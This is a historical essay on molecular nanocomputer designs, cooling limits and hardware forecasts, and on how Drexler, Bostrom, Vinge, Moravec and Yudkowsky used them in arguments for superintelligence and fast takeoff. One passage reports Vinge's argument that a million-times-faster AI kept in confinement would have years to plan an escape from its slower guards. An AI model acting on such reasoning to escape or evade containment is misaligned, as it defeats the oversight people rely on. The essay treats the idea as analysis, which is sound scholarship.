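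Drexler concluded that a cubic centimetre would be ample, but his later designs were bulkier. His 1992 rod-logic computer takes up 0.064 cubic microns, so 10^15 of them would fill 64 cubic centimetres. The fast memory would need another 3 cubic centimetres at Freitas's density for register rods. Together they would fill a cube about 4 centimetres wide, still far smaller than a brain. A simpler processor might be enough for one synapse, though, and nearly 19,000 rod-logic gates would fit in 0.0003 cubic microns.

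Short wires would let such a device run ten million times as fast as a brain if it could get rid of the heat. Drexler therefore described a more cautious version that runs a million times as fast as a brain and gives off a million times as much heat. It is a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, with a high-pressure water pipe bolted to the top. It draws 15 megawatts and heats three tons of water a minute almost to boiling. These figures are roughly consistent, since three tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second, which would absorb 15 megawatts by warming 72°C.

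Fifteen megawatts for a million brains' worth of thought is 15 watts per brain, slightly less than a real brain uses, so the machine is barely more energy-efficient than biology. Drexler assumed about the same efficiency when he took up an idea from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, of putting 10,000 cooperating minds in one building. He said a large power plant could run each of them at 10,000 times human speed, which would take 1.5 gigawatts at 15 watts per brain's worth of thought.

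Drexler wrote in his notes that the heat assumption might be pessimistic. Signals a million times faster need a million times the current, and heating rises with the square of the current. But copper conducts about 40 million times as well as nerve tissue, so the heat would rise only 25,000-fold, reducing the 15 megawatts to about 0.4. That figure covers only the wires. If all 10^15 computers used 60 nanowatts each, as in the 1992 design, they would draw 60 megawatts, four times the power of the whole mug. They would have to be simpler or sit idle most of the time.

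The mug would be valuable even if it saved no energy. In ten seconds, it would do about 2,800 hours of thinking, roughly what an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days, and use about a dollar's worth of electricity at 1986 prices.

### From instructions to brains

Rod logic gave the forecasters more exact numbers. Freitas puts it at 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre and 10^16 per second per watt. Dividing Bostrom's range for the brain by these figures gives the following:

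| | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of cube | 0.02 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Power | 10 milliwatts | 10 watts |
| Brains per cubic centimetre | 10^8 | 10^5 |

The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain hardly affects the claim about size. A thousand times the volume is only ten times the width, so even a machine matching the high estimate would fit into something like a grain of fine sand. Power use, however, grows in direct proportion to the estimate, from about a two-thousandth of a brain's power at the low end to half at the high end, which is hardly better than Drexler's mug.

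A full cubic centimetre, roughly the size of the sugar cube in Bostrom's later comparison, would carry out 10^22 instructions per second, equivalent to 100,000 to 100 million brains. Drexler's 1986 device, equivalent to one brain running one million to ten million times as fast in the same space, falls in the middle of that range.

Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, finds the efficiency figure plausible but vague, and complains that the book never shows the calculation. The figure's accuracy depends on the 60-nanowatt estimate behind it. Rintamaki adds that researchers later found more kinds of friction than Drexler had allowed for. If drag were a thousand times Drexler's figure and a slower clock compensated for it, a brain at the high estimate would still fit into a cube about 0.7 millimetres wide, but it would need 50 watts, more than a human brain uses.

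### Getting the heat out

The sugar cube's megawatt of heat would boil away a bathtub of water in a few minutes. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed carrying the heat away through branching pipes, which would need an unusual coolant.

The pipes branch like blood vessels, so that every computer has a narrow channel close by while most of the flow travels through wide ones. Freitas gives Murray's law, under which pumping wastes the least energy when the cube of a pipe's radius equals the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii. When a pipe splits into two equal branches, each should be about 79% as wide as the original. Thirty such splits narrow a pipe from 1 millimetre to 1 micron.

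The coolant is a slurry of ice particles, each less than a micron across, in a thin liquid such as pentane. Each particle has a flexible shell that keeps it from clumping with the others and lets it change size as it melts and refreezes. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, and by Freitas's figures it absorbs about seven times as much as the same volume of water warming by 10°C. Rintamaki reports that the slurry can be 40% ice by volume. At that concentration it is 3.6 times as viscous as pure pentane but still flows more easily than cold water.

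A litre of this slurry absorbs about 120 kilojoules, so removing 100 kilowatts takes a flow of 0.83 litres a second. If the inlets covered a quarter of one face of the cube, the slurry would enter at about 33 metres per second. Removing the full megawatt would require ten times that speed.

Drexler himself claimed the lower figure. According to Rintamaki, the opening page of *Nanosystems* lists the cooling of cubic-centimetre systems at about 100 kilowatts, along with "compact" parallel computers running at 10^15 MIPS. That is 10^21 instructions per second, exactly what 100 kilowatts could support at 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Cooling therefore cuts the sugar cube's capacity to a tenth, or 10,000 to 10 million brains.

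A designer could also keep the heat to 100 kilowatts by filling the cube and running every computer at about 18% of full speed, provided that all losses except erasure fall with the square of the speed. The cube would then do about 70% more work than a mostly empty one whose computers run at full speed.

Spread over the cube's six faces, 100 kilowatts is nearly 17 kilowatts per square centimetre. *Electronics Cooling*, a 2012 presentation by Davidson, gives about 30 watts per square centimetre for ordinary microprocessors and 2.5 kilowatts for high-power vacuum tubes, which is about a seventh of the cube's figure. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a slide comparing cooling methods, lists Drexler's cooling pipes at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. The pipes carry heat out from the interior, so not all of it would have to leave through the cube's surface. But someone would have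 to manufacture them and refreeze the ice in a refrigerator outside the cube. Moving 100 kilowatts from 0°C to a room at 27°C takes at least another 10 kilowatts.

Frank and Knight assumed that ordinary cooling could remove 100 watts per square centimetre. At that rate, the cube could use only 600 watts, which would give it the computing power of 60 to 60,000 brains.

### What the conversion leaves out

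These totals count the processors for each brain but almost no memory. If a copy of a brain needs one byte for each of Drexler's 10^15 synapses, its memory would take up 0.8 cubic millimetres at Freitas's density for register rods. Its processors would take up at most a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, so memory would determine the size of the machine.

A cubic centimetre filled with this memory would have room for about 1,250 different minds, far fewer than the estimated processing power could run. Molecular tape could hold a thousand times as many, but they would think more slowly. The cube is therefore better suited to running a few minds very fast than millions at once.

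Speed also creates a problem, because the processors have to exchange signals. A brain at the high estimate would need 100 million rod-logic computers, each doing the work of about 10 million synapses and constantly sending results to the others. The 60 nanowatts covers the movement of rods inside a computer 400 nanometres wide. A message to a computer a millimetre away has to travel 2,500 times as far, and the conversion includes no energy or space for it. Freitas notes that his survey does not explicitly address computer architecture.

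Signal delay also matters, because a mechanical signal takes about a microsecond to cross a centimetre of diamond. For a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one, this would be like a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is normal in a brain, but for one running 10 million times as fast it would be like ten seconds. The cooled sugar cube could run a mind at the slower speed if the high estimate of the brain's computing power is right, and at the faster speed if the low estimate is. The faster mind would need electrical or optical connections, which Drexler's 1986 design already had.

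An instruction also differs from an event in the brain. Divided among 10^15 synapses, 10^17 instructions per second gives each synapse 100 instructions a second. Neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, so a busy synapse would get about one instruction per signal. The low estimate gives each synapse one instruction every ten seconds, which is much too little to imitate the brain part by part. That estimate makes sense only if a program can do the brain's work with far fewer operations than the brain uses.

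Someone would have to write that program, and Drexler had turned to copying because he could not predict when anyone would. The forecasts' most attractive claims depended on different assumptions. Copying a brain avoided the software problem, but it required at least as much computation as the high estimate, and therefore about as much power as a real brain. Running a mind on 10 milliwatts required efficient software that nobody knew how to write. Copying also required molecular machines to map the brain, so both the computer and the data to run on it depended on the same unbuilt technology.

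### Jupiter brains

Members of the Extropians mailing list discussed computers far larger than a sugar cube, including planet-sized "Jupiter brains". Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, thought the idea most probably came from Perry Metzger, a member of the list. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg discussed it at greater length in *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999).

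Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, sets out the two main constraints, signal delay and heat. For all parts of a computer to work in step, a signal must cross it in about one cycle. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine with a one-nanosecond cycle can be no wider than that. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, could run at only 25 cycles a second, slower than a busy neuron. It could still contain fast, compact parts that worked mostly on their own and exchanged signals occasionally, but it would then be more like a civilisation than a single quick mind.

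Heat is harder to work around. A ball that cools only by glowing can have a radius of at most

R = 3σT⁴ / P,

where T is its surface temperature, P is the heat it produces per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The post sets T at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. A ball producing heat as densely as a human brain could then have a radius of 2 kilometres. One producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could reach only 29 centimetres. Solid rod logic at full speed gives off 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so its limit would be 0.03 millimetres.

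A planet-sized machine would have to produce less than 5 watts per cubic metre, about a two-hundred-billionth of the heat from solid rod logic. Running reversible logic slowly would help. In the post's example, quantum-dot logic at full speed could fill a ball with a radius of 470 metres. Slowing it to 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The volume grows a billionfold, so the whole machine does about 30 million times as much work.

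Pumping coolant through the interior allows denser machines, but the pipes take up room. The post's formula leaves about 0.5% of the volume for computing in a ball of full-speed quantum dots with a radius of 1 kilometre. (The post gives 0.1%, apparently because it multiplies by a factor where it should divide.) Running the dots at 3% speed raises the share to 86%. The calculation ignores the wiring between parts. Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier.

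### Matrioshka brains

Robert Bradbury, who was exploring the limits of computing at the same time as Sandberg, wanted to use the entire output of a star. His Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of shells of computers around the star. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. He explained in a December 1999 message, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, that the shells radiate only outwards, so each must be cooler than the one inside it and have more radiating surface. The outermost shell could be almost as cold as empty space.

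Cold shells are useful because the Landauer limit falls with temperature, and a shell facing deep space needs no refrigerator. But a colder shell must be larger to radiate the same power. To radiate all the Sun's power at 300 kelvin, the outermost shell would need a radius 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit could take a tenth of the energy, but the shell would have to be 100 times as wide, reaching well beyond Neptune.

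*M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message from July 1999, estimates that such a machine could use 80–90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell, and would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thought capacity of all humanity. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which would power about 4 × 10^42 instructions per second at rod logic's efficiency. At the high estimate for the brain, the roughly six billion people alive in 1999 could together perform 6 × 10^26 instructions per second. The ratio is 6 × 10^15, which is within the message's range.

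As with Drexler's mug, the result hardly depends on how efficient the computers are. Six billion human brains use about 120 gigawatts, and the Sun's output is 3 × 10^15 times that, so machines no more efficient than brains would give almost the same answer. At rod-logic density, the processors would fit into a ball only about 90 kilometres wide. The shells would consist mostly of equipment for collecting energy, storing data and radiating heat.

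Light would take about two days to cross the 30-kelvin shell. In the July message, the machine therefore communicates mostly inwards, where the distances are shorter.

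## What the hardware projections added to arguments for superintelligence

In the 1990s, writers on superintelligence used projections of computer power to predict when it would arrive, to argue that artificial minds could think far faster than people, and to avoid the problem that nobody knew how to program such a mind. Molecular computers made little difference to most of the predicted dates. They mattered much more to the claims about speed, and the best-known argument for avoiding the programming problem required them.

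### Dates from ordinary computers

Bostrom's dates depended on his estimates of how much computing a brain does. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. He took the low estimate, 10^14, from Moravec's work on robot vision.

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. The retina's circuitry detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient computer program needs at least 100 instructions to process one patch once, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as this circuitry. If all nervous tissue does the same amount of computing for its weight, the whole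 brain is equivalent to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. Five years earlier, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he had equated the brain to only ten thousand retinas, about a tenth as much computing power.

Bostrom assumed that computer speed would double every twelve to eighteen months, so raising his high estimate tenfold would delay the date by only three to five years. At that rate, he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines of that power.

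Superintelligence would also need software. Bostrom hoped that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's learning rules and initial wiring for programmers to imitate them, and his "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years. He thought the brain might need surprisingly little built-in structure. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part learned to respond to visual features.

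None of this required molecular computers, which is why Bostrom could leave nanotechnology to a footnote. But he trusted Moore's law only until about 2012, so the trend could support his dates for 10^14 but not his later ones for 10^17. A design like rod logic could not fill that gap, because it might show that such a speed was possible but not that it would come by 2024. (In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 and gave it a probability of less than 50%.)

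Moravec extrapolated the computing power that a given sum of money would buy. He plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 and found that the doubling time had fallen from two years to eighteen months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. In 1999, he wrote that a typical personal computer would have to become a million times as powerful to match a brain, and that this would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year. His 30 or 40 years fit the earlier doubling times of eighteen months and two years. His date of 2040 for robots with human intellectual abilities therefore allowed for a considerable slowdown.

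Moravec also used the hardware figures to explain why AI had disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 ones, so their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, which he reckoned was the brainpower of an insect. Bostrom repeated this argument to argue that past failures were no reason to expect future ones. It does show that the early programs had very little computing power, but faster computers would not have helped if researchers also lacked the right ideas.

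The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term "the Singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he relied "largely" on the hardware trend when he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than was generally assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of 10^10.

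At one doubling every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes fifteen years and a factor of 10^10 takes fifty, which would put parity in about 2042. Vinge feared that if the larger factor was needed, parity might never come, because chips would become too complicated for human engineers to design without the help of intelligent machines, and progress in hardware would level off.

Eugene Leitl was one of the few who made the date depend on nanotechnology. In November 1996, he told the Extropians list that computers were "in the saturation zone already". He expected one more jump when machines with very many processors became common, after which progress would halt at the limits of optical chip manufacture until nanotechnology arrived. He pointed out that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising, and complained that his home computer from two generations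 earlier had started up in about a second.

Kurzweil's dates depended partly on a successor to silicon. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match one human brain by about 2020 and a thousand brains by 2029. He also expected flat silicon chips to stop improving by about 2020. On that schedule, silicon could just about match one brain, but matching a thousand would require a new technology.

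In a speech, *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil described Moore's law as a corollary of a broader law about the quickening pace of technology, which he traced back to the beginning of recorded history. Computing had already changed technologies four times between mechanical parts and integrated circuits, so he expected another replacement when chips reached their limits, and he did not tie his forecast to any particular device. Four replacements are weak evidence for a law. Laboratory work on nanotubes and molecular switches made the next one more believable, but none of those devices was close to being a product.

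Kurzweil reasoned about nanotechnology in the same way. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubled every decade, so a century's worth would take only 25 years. That figure is correct if progress runs at twice today's rate from the first year. If the rate starts at today's level and rises smoothly, the answer is 30 years. The bigger problem is that nobody can measure "a century of progress", and a general speed-up in technology need not apply to one especially hard branch of chemistry.

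### From faster computers to faster minds

Drexler's machines gave people a reason, beyond a date for brain-scale hardware, to expect great changes afterwards, because they suggested that an artificial mind could work a million times faster than a human one. He imagined a water-cooled, mug-sized machine that would do an engineer's year of work in ten seconds, and wrote that "In an hour, it completes the work of centuries." He expected technology to make "a great upward leap" as such machines designed their successors and everything else. Progress in each field would stop when it reached the limits set by natural law.

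Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but he was less impressed by speed alone. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog thinking for a thousand years, at any speed, would have one human insight. Strong superhumanity would need a better mind, and he thought most speculation was mistakenly limited to the weak kind.

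Even so, Vinge thought weak superhumanity was enough to defeat one of Drexler's safety proposals, to confine advanced AI and examine its results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who thought a million times more slowly. For every minute a guard spent thinking, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan an escape. This argument hardly depends on molecular hardware, since a prisoner who thought only a thousand times faster would still have nearly three years for each of the guard's days.

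Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage member of the Extropians list and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, turned speed into a formula. Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list on 18 November. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces its opening, which starts from a doubling of computer speed every two years. Those are two years of work by human engineers. If AIs take over the work, he argued, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on:

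2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

By this reasoning, computers become infinitely fast four years after AIs match human researchers. Yudkowsky arrived at 2021 using then-current figures for computer speed, doubling time and the brain's processing power, though he wrote that he would "like to do it sooner".

A real series would stop at the limits of physics, so the infinity need not be taken literally. Molecular designs suggested how far away those limits were. If the limits allowed a millionfold increase in speed, the series would have twenty doublings. The last would take two minutes, and in that time the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

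The formula leaves out manufacturing time, which faster minds do not shorten. If thinking takes eighteen months of the first two-year cycle and building the factory takes the other six, each doubling of speed halves the thinking time but leaves the building time unchanged. Ten doublings then take about three years of thinking and five of building, or eight in all, compared with twenty at the human pace. Each doubling still takes at least six months, so speed cannot become infinite in a finite time. A curve like Yudkowsky's requires manufacturing to speed up along with thought, which assemblers were expected to make possible.

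Leitl rejected the starting premise that computer power was still doubling every two years. He also doubted that new machines had made anyone's work much faster. Yudkowsky later made a related point in his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or could borrow some from ten years in the future, and thought it a mistake to expect a dramatic change in the pace of Moore's law. Better tools help engineers with only part of the job, while the formula is about engineers who themselves think faster.

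Chess offers some evidence on whether more computing produces better thinking. By Moravec's account, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of moves they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 rating points for each doubling. A later post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy questions the idea of an intelligence explosion on the grounds that ratings climbed in a straight line for decades while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The straight line is partly due to the rating scale. Each extra 80 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.6, so those odds grow exponentially when ratings rise steadily.

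The comparison bears more on Vinge's strong superhumanity than on the weak kind. A mind running twice as fast finishes the same work in half the time, regardless of any change in its chess rating. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, estimated that if Moore's law alone doubled their speed every two years, machines would think more than a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years of reaching human level. He acknowledged that AI research might also bring diminishing returns after the easy improvements had been made.

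If computer speed doubled every two years, a millionfold speed-up would take forty years. Drexler's proposed molecular computers were projected to provide that speed-up as soon as someone built one. This was molecular computing's main contribution to the case for a sudden change.

### Uploads before AI

Faster hardware could not produce superintelligence without a mind to run on it. An upload, a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer, would provide one without anyone having to invent it. Drexler had compared this to photocopying a page, which can be done without reading it.

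Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to upload human minds before they learned to write human-level AI. He was mainly interested in how cheaply uploads could copy themselves. He expected their numbers to grow quickly and their wages to fall, while total wealth rose. A passage quoted in the essay *Pattern Identity* describes uploads with bodies 7 millimetres tall that would move and think 260 times as fast as ordinary people, each using 16 watts. Billions could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling, but a billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large power stations.

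In September 1998 Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's ideas. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did so, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list. On the third day, Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, offered the list a way to argue for the Singularity without making any assumption about how hard it is to program a superintelligence. The argument goes as follows:

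1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, people will build a general assembler.
2. They will use it to upload human beings.
3. They will also use it to build very fast computers. Drexler had already sketched a simple mechanical one, the size of a sugar cube, with a million times the processing power of a human brain.
4. The best human minds can therefore run so fast that they experience over two thousand years in a single day.
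5. In that time, they will "almost certainly" design better computers, such as electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers.
6. They can test their ideas in a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speeds, so slow human experimenters will not hold them up.
7. Given enough raw materials, they can build bigger and faster computers to run on, all within 24 hours.

Bostrom concluded that the Singularity would come no later than uploading, and might come sooner. The uploads could then turn the Earth into computers if they chose.

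### Three jobs for one assembler

The post gives a rough date for the assembler but no argument that anyone will build one. It relies on assemblers to scan the brain, build the computer and run the laboratory, so a reader who doubts that they will exist has no reason to accept anything that follows. Drexler, by contrast, thought that automated engineering would speed up the arrival of assemblers, and many people now hope that AI will solve the problems of nanotechnology. Using AI to justify assemblers and assemblers to justify AI is circular. Bostrom avoided this by assuming that human engineers would build assemblers without AI, but his argument then supports only the claim that superintelligence will follow if there are assemblers.

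It also leaves a gap between the first assembler and the first upload, and Bostrom's 24 hours begin only after that gap. Before any fast minds exist, people thinking at normal speed have to design the scanner, the sugar-cube computer and a program that turns the scan into a working brain. In *Re: Uploading and Nanotech* (1998), Dan Clemmensen, another list member, thought nanotechnology a much easier problem than uploading, partly because many proposed uploading methods needed nanotechnology first. In a 1999 exchange on the list, one member put convenient, harmless uploading in 2060, and another scoffed that this was 45 years after the first assembler.

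### How fast an upload would run

The designers of a brain scanner would need to know which features of a neuron matter, just as the designers of a photocopier know that only the dark and light areas of a page matter. Bostrom admitted in his own paper that nobody knew how much of the detail a simulation could leave out. In 2000 he described what he called a "science-fiction-like" procedure, which he credited to Merkle among others, in which tiny machines take apart a frozen brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse.

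The amount of detail also determines the speed. With Drexler's cooling system, a sugar cube of rod logic could carry out about 10^21 instructions per second. If a single upload had all of that to itself, one day would give it the following:

| Computing needed for one brain | Speed-up | Time experienced in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec's estimate) | 10 million | 27,000 years |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 2,700 years |
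| 10^17 (Bostrom's high estimate) | 10,000 | 27 years |
| 2 × 10^19 (detailed neurons) | 50 | 50 days |

The last figure comes from the 2005 postscript to Bostrom's paper, which scales up the Blue Brain project's plan to simulate neurons in fine detail. His post implies about 10^15, which is towards the low end of his range. But copying a brain part by part takes at least as much computing power as the high estimate, so an upload belongs in the lower half of the table, where it would experience at most 27 years in a day.

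At a million-fold speed-up, mechanical signals would also be too slow to link distant parts of the cube. The upload would need electrical or optical connections from the start, although it doesn't invent electronic nanocomputers until Bostrom's fifth step.

Bryan Moss (1998), who answered the post two days later, raised a different doubt about speed. He thought that chaos might play an important role in the brain and that digital computers simulate chaotic systems badly. If minds needed special analogue hardware, they might run no faster than everyone else. Chaos does make it impossible to predict exactly what a particular brain will do next, but an upload only has to behave like a person, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without correctly predicting next month's.

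### What a day of fast thinking could produce

Moss also asked how many uploads the plan would need. He guessed that a lone human with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a whole society. Vinge had a similar worry about endurance, and thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time".

According to Bostrom's paper, designing a new chip in the late 1990s took about 400 engineers. The 2,700 years of work that one upload does in a day equals almost seven years of work by a team that size. That might be enough for a good new chip or two, but "almost certainly" sounds too confident for quantum computers and an entirely new kind of electronics. At 27 years per day, the upload would need more than two weeks to match one year of the team's work.

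More uploads would help, and copying the first one would be easy. A computer the size of a sugar cube could store about a thousand minds, but they would have to share its processing power, so the total amount of thinking would increase only if more computers were added. A few hundred fast uploads with different skills could plausibly do what Bostrom described, though it would probably take them more than a day.

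### Whether experiments can keep up

An upload thinking a million times faster than a person would find ordinary laboratory work almost motionless. Bostrom's solution was to use molecular-scale laboratory equipment. Drexler had said that nanoscale arms would perform a million motions per second, which the upload would experience as one per second. That is a comfortable working pace, so Bostrom's solution would work for experiments on a few molecules.

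Bigger objects take much longer. If each motion places one atom, an arm needs about 83 minutes to build one of Drexler's 5-billion-atom computers, and the upload waits 158 subjective years for it. A thousand arms working together could cut the wait to about two subjective months. Some processes cannot go faster. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would divide once every 38 subjective years, and testing a drug on people or a metal part for wear would take even longer.

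Drexler had considered this difficulty in 1986. He argued that engineers run many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable, with tiny cracks and impurities that vary with processing. Objects with every atom in place would behave as calculated, so designers would test them only when testing was quicker than calculating or when they lacked basic knowledge. They could also run a million experiments at once. This would save a lot of time in routine engineering, but less when each experiment depends on the result of the last or when basic knowledge is missing, as it probably would be for the first people trying to build a new kind of computer.

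The 24-hour limit depends just as heavily on how fast assemblers work. A 2002 message to another mailing list, *Paths to the Singularity*, argues that assemblers would let people build computing capacity "nearly instantaneously", and that the computers need not have molecular parts. Drexler's simplest assembler would take about 28 hours to copy itself, so Bostrom's 24 hours would pass before it finished the first copy. Growing from one assembler to a kilogram of them takes 61 doublings, or about ten weeks. With arms that place a million atoms per second, each copy would take 20 seconds and the kilogram about 20 minutes, provided that raw materials, power and cooling were sufficient.

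Hanson chose not to examine these steps at the time. In a message quoted in Yudkowsky (1998), he said he had not answered Bostrom's argument because Vinge "explicitly disavows" it, and he wanted the debate to stay on Vinge's version. He complained that discussions of the Singularity split into so many scenarios that none received enough criticism. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test and that people could argue usefully only about specific models. He was right about the need for specific models, and Bostrom's argument provided one.

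A more modest version of the argument passes these tests. If people can upload a brain, and computers keep getting faster, the upload will eventually think much faster than any human. Bostrom made this claim in his 2005 postscript without relying on the sugar cube or the single day. This version still requires a way to scan brains, but it works with any sufficiently powerful computer.

### Later uses

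Bostrom cited Drexler's design for a sugar-cube-sized computer again in 2003, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He argued that at least one of three things is very probably true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to become technologically mature, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument requires mature civilisations to have enough computing power to simulate huge numbers of minds. As evidence that they would, Bostrom gave the speed of Drexler's design, 10^21 instructions per second, and an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a planet.

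About 100 billion people have lived so far. If each lived for 50 years, all their thinking would total between 10^34 and 10^37 operations, using Bostrom's estimates for the brain. The planet-sized computer could repeat it in about 15 microseconds at most. The speed given for that computer is probably too high for rod logic. An Earth-sized ball of rod logic, cooled only by radiating heat at 3,600 kelvin, could execute about 4 × 10^37 instructions per second and would need less than half a second to repeat the same thinking.

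The simulation argument therefore assumes much less about the technology than the 1998 post did. It does not depend on when anyone builds the computer, how fast a single mind runs on it or whether experiments keep up. A millionfold error in the hardware estimate would hardly affect it. People who reject it usually dispute whether a simulated brain would be conscious, or how to reason about one's own place among so many observers.

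Uploading, the Singularity and the simulation argument became closely linked in popular discussion. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the novelist Charles Stross treats Vinge's essay, Moravec's account of uploading and Bostrom's argument as required reading, then explains why he doubts that a Singularity is coming. In Bostrom's post, uploads create the fast machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, instead suggests that people may eventually have to upload, leaving their biological brains behind, to match the speed and capacity of machines.

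People also continued to make the argument from speed without assuming molecular computers. *Why might we expect a fast takeoff?*, an explanatory text for newcomers to AI risk, describes a hypothetical AI as capable as Einstein that makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. On the fastest supercomputer of 2016, it would run two hundred times as fast and make one roughly every week. On a machine a hundred times faster again, it would need only a few hours. This is the same argument as Drexler's mug, applied to ordinary silicon, but it has a weakness that the mug did not. Supercomputers get most of their power from having more processors, which makes it easy to run many Einsteins side by side but does not necessarily make any one of them think faster.

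By 2008 the debate had largely moved from hardware to software. In a long exchange of blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI that could improve itself would do so very quickly. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list that the debate was partly about how a "seed AI", one able to redesign itself, would develop, and partly about how long Moore's law would last and how nanotechnology would work.

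Recent arguments follow the same course. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems. The loop closely resembles Yudkowsky's 1996 series, with better algorithms in place of faster chips. New software does not need a new factory, so the loop avoids the manufacturing delay that assemblers were supposed to remove, and it can run on chips that AI companies already own.

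## How ordinary silicon reached brain-scale computing

AI companies train and run their models on conventional silicon chips. Supercomputers made from such chips reached the bottom of the estimated range for the brain's computing power in 2005 and the top in 2018, both within the periods Bostrom had forecast, without molecular parts or reversible logic. But these supercomputers are far larger and use far more power than the machines the nanotechnologists envisioned.

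### The dates

Blue Gene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the first supercomputer to pass 10^14 operations per second. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), an edition of the half-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists it at 1.37 × 10^14. It had 65,536 processor cores running at 700 MHz and drew 716 kilowatts, according to TOP500. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom put its speed at 2.6 × 10^14 and noted that it had exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain. (In 2000 he had reported that IBM was aiming for over 10^15 by about 2005.)

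Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first machine to exceed 10^17 operations per second, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). It reached 1.22 × 10^17 in June 2018, beating the previous record of 9.3 × 10^16, held by China's Sunway TaihuLight. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the current leader's speed as 2.198 × 10^18, about 22 times the high estimate for the brain.

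| Date | Fastest supercomputer | Operations per second | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Bostrom's starting point | 1.5 × 10^12 | – |
| June 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 1.4 × 10^14 | 14 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 16 months |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 24 months |

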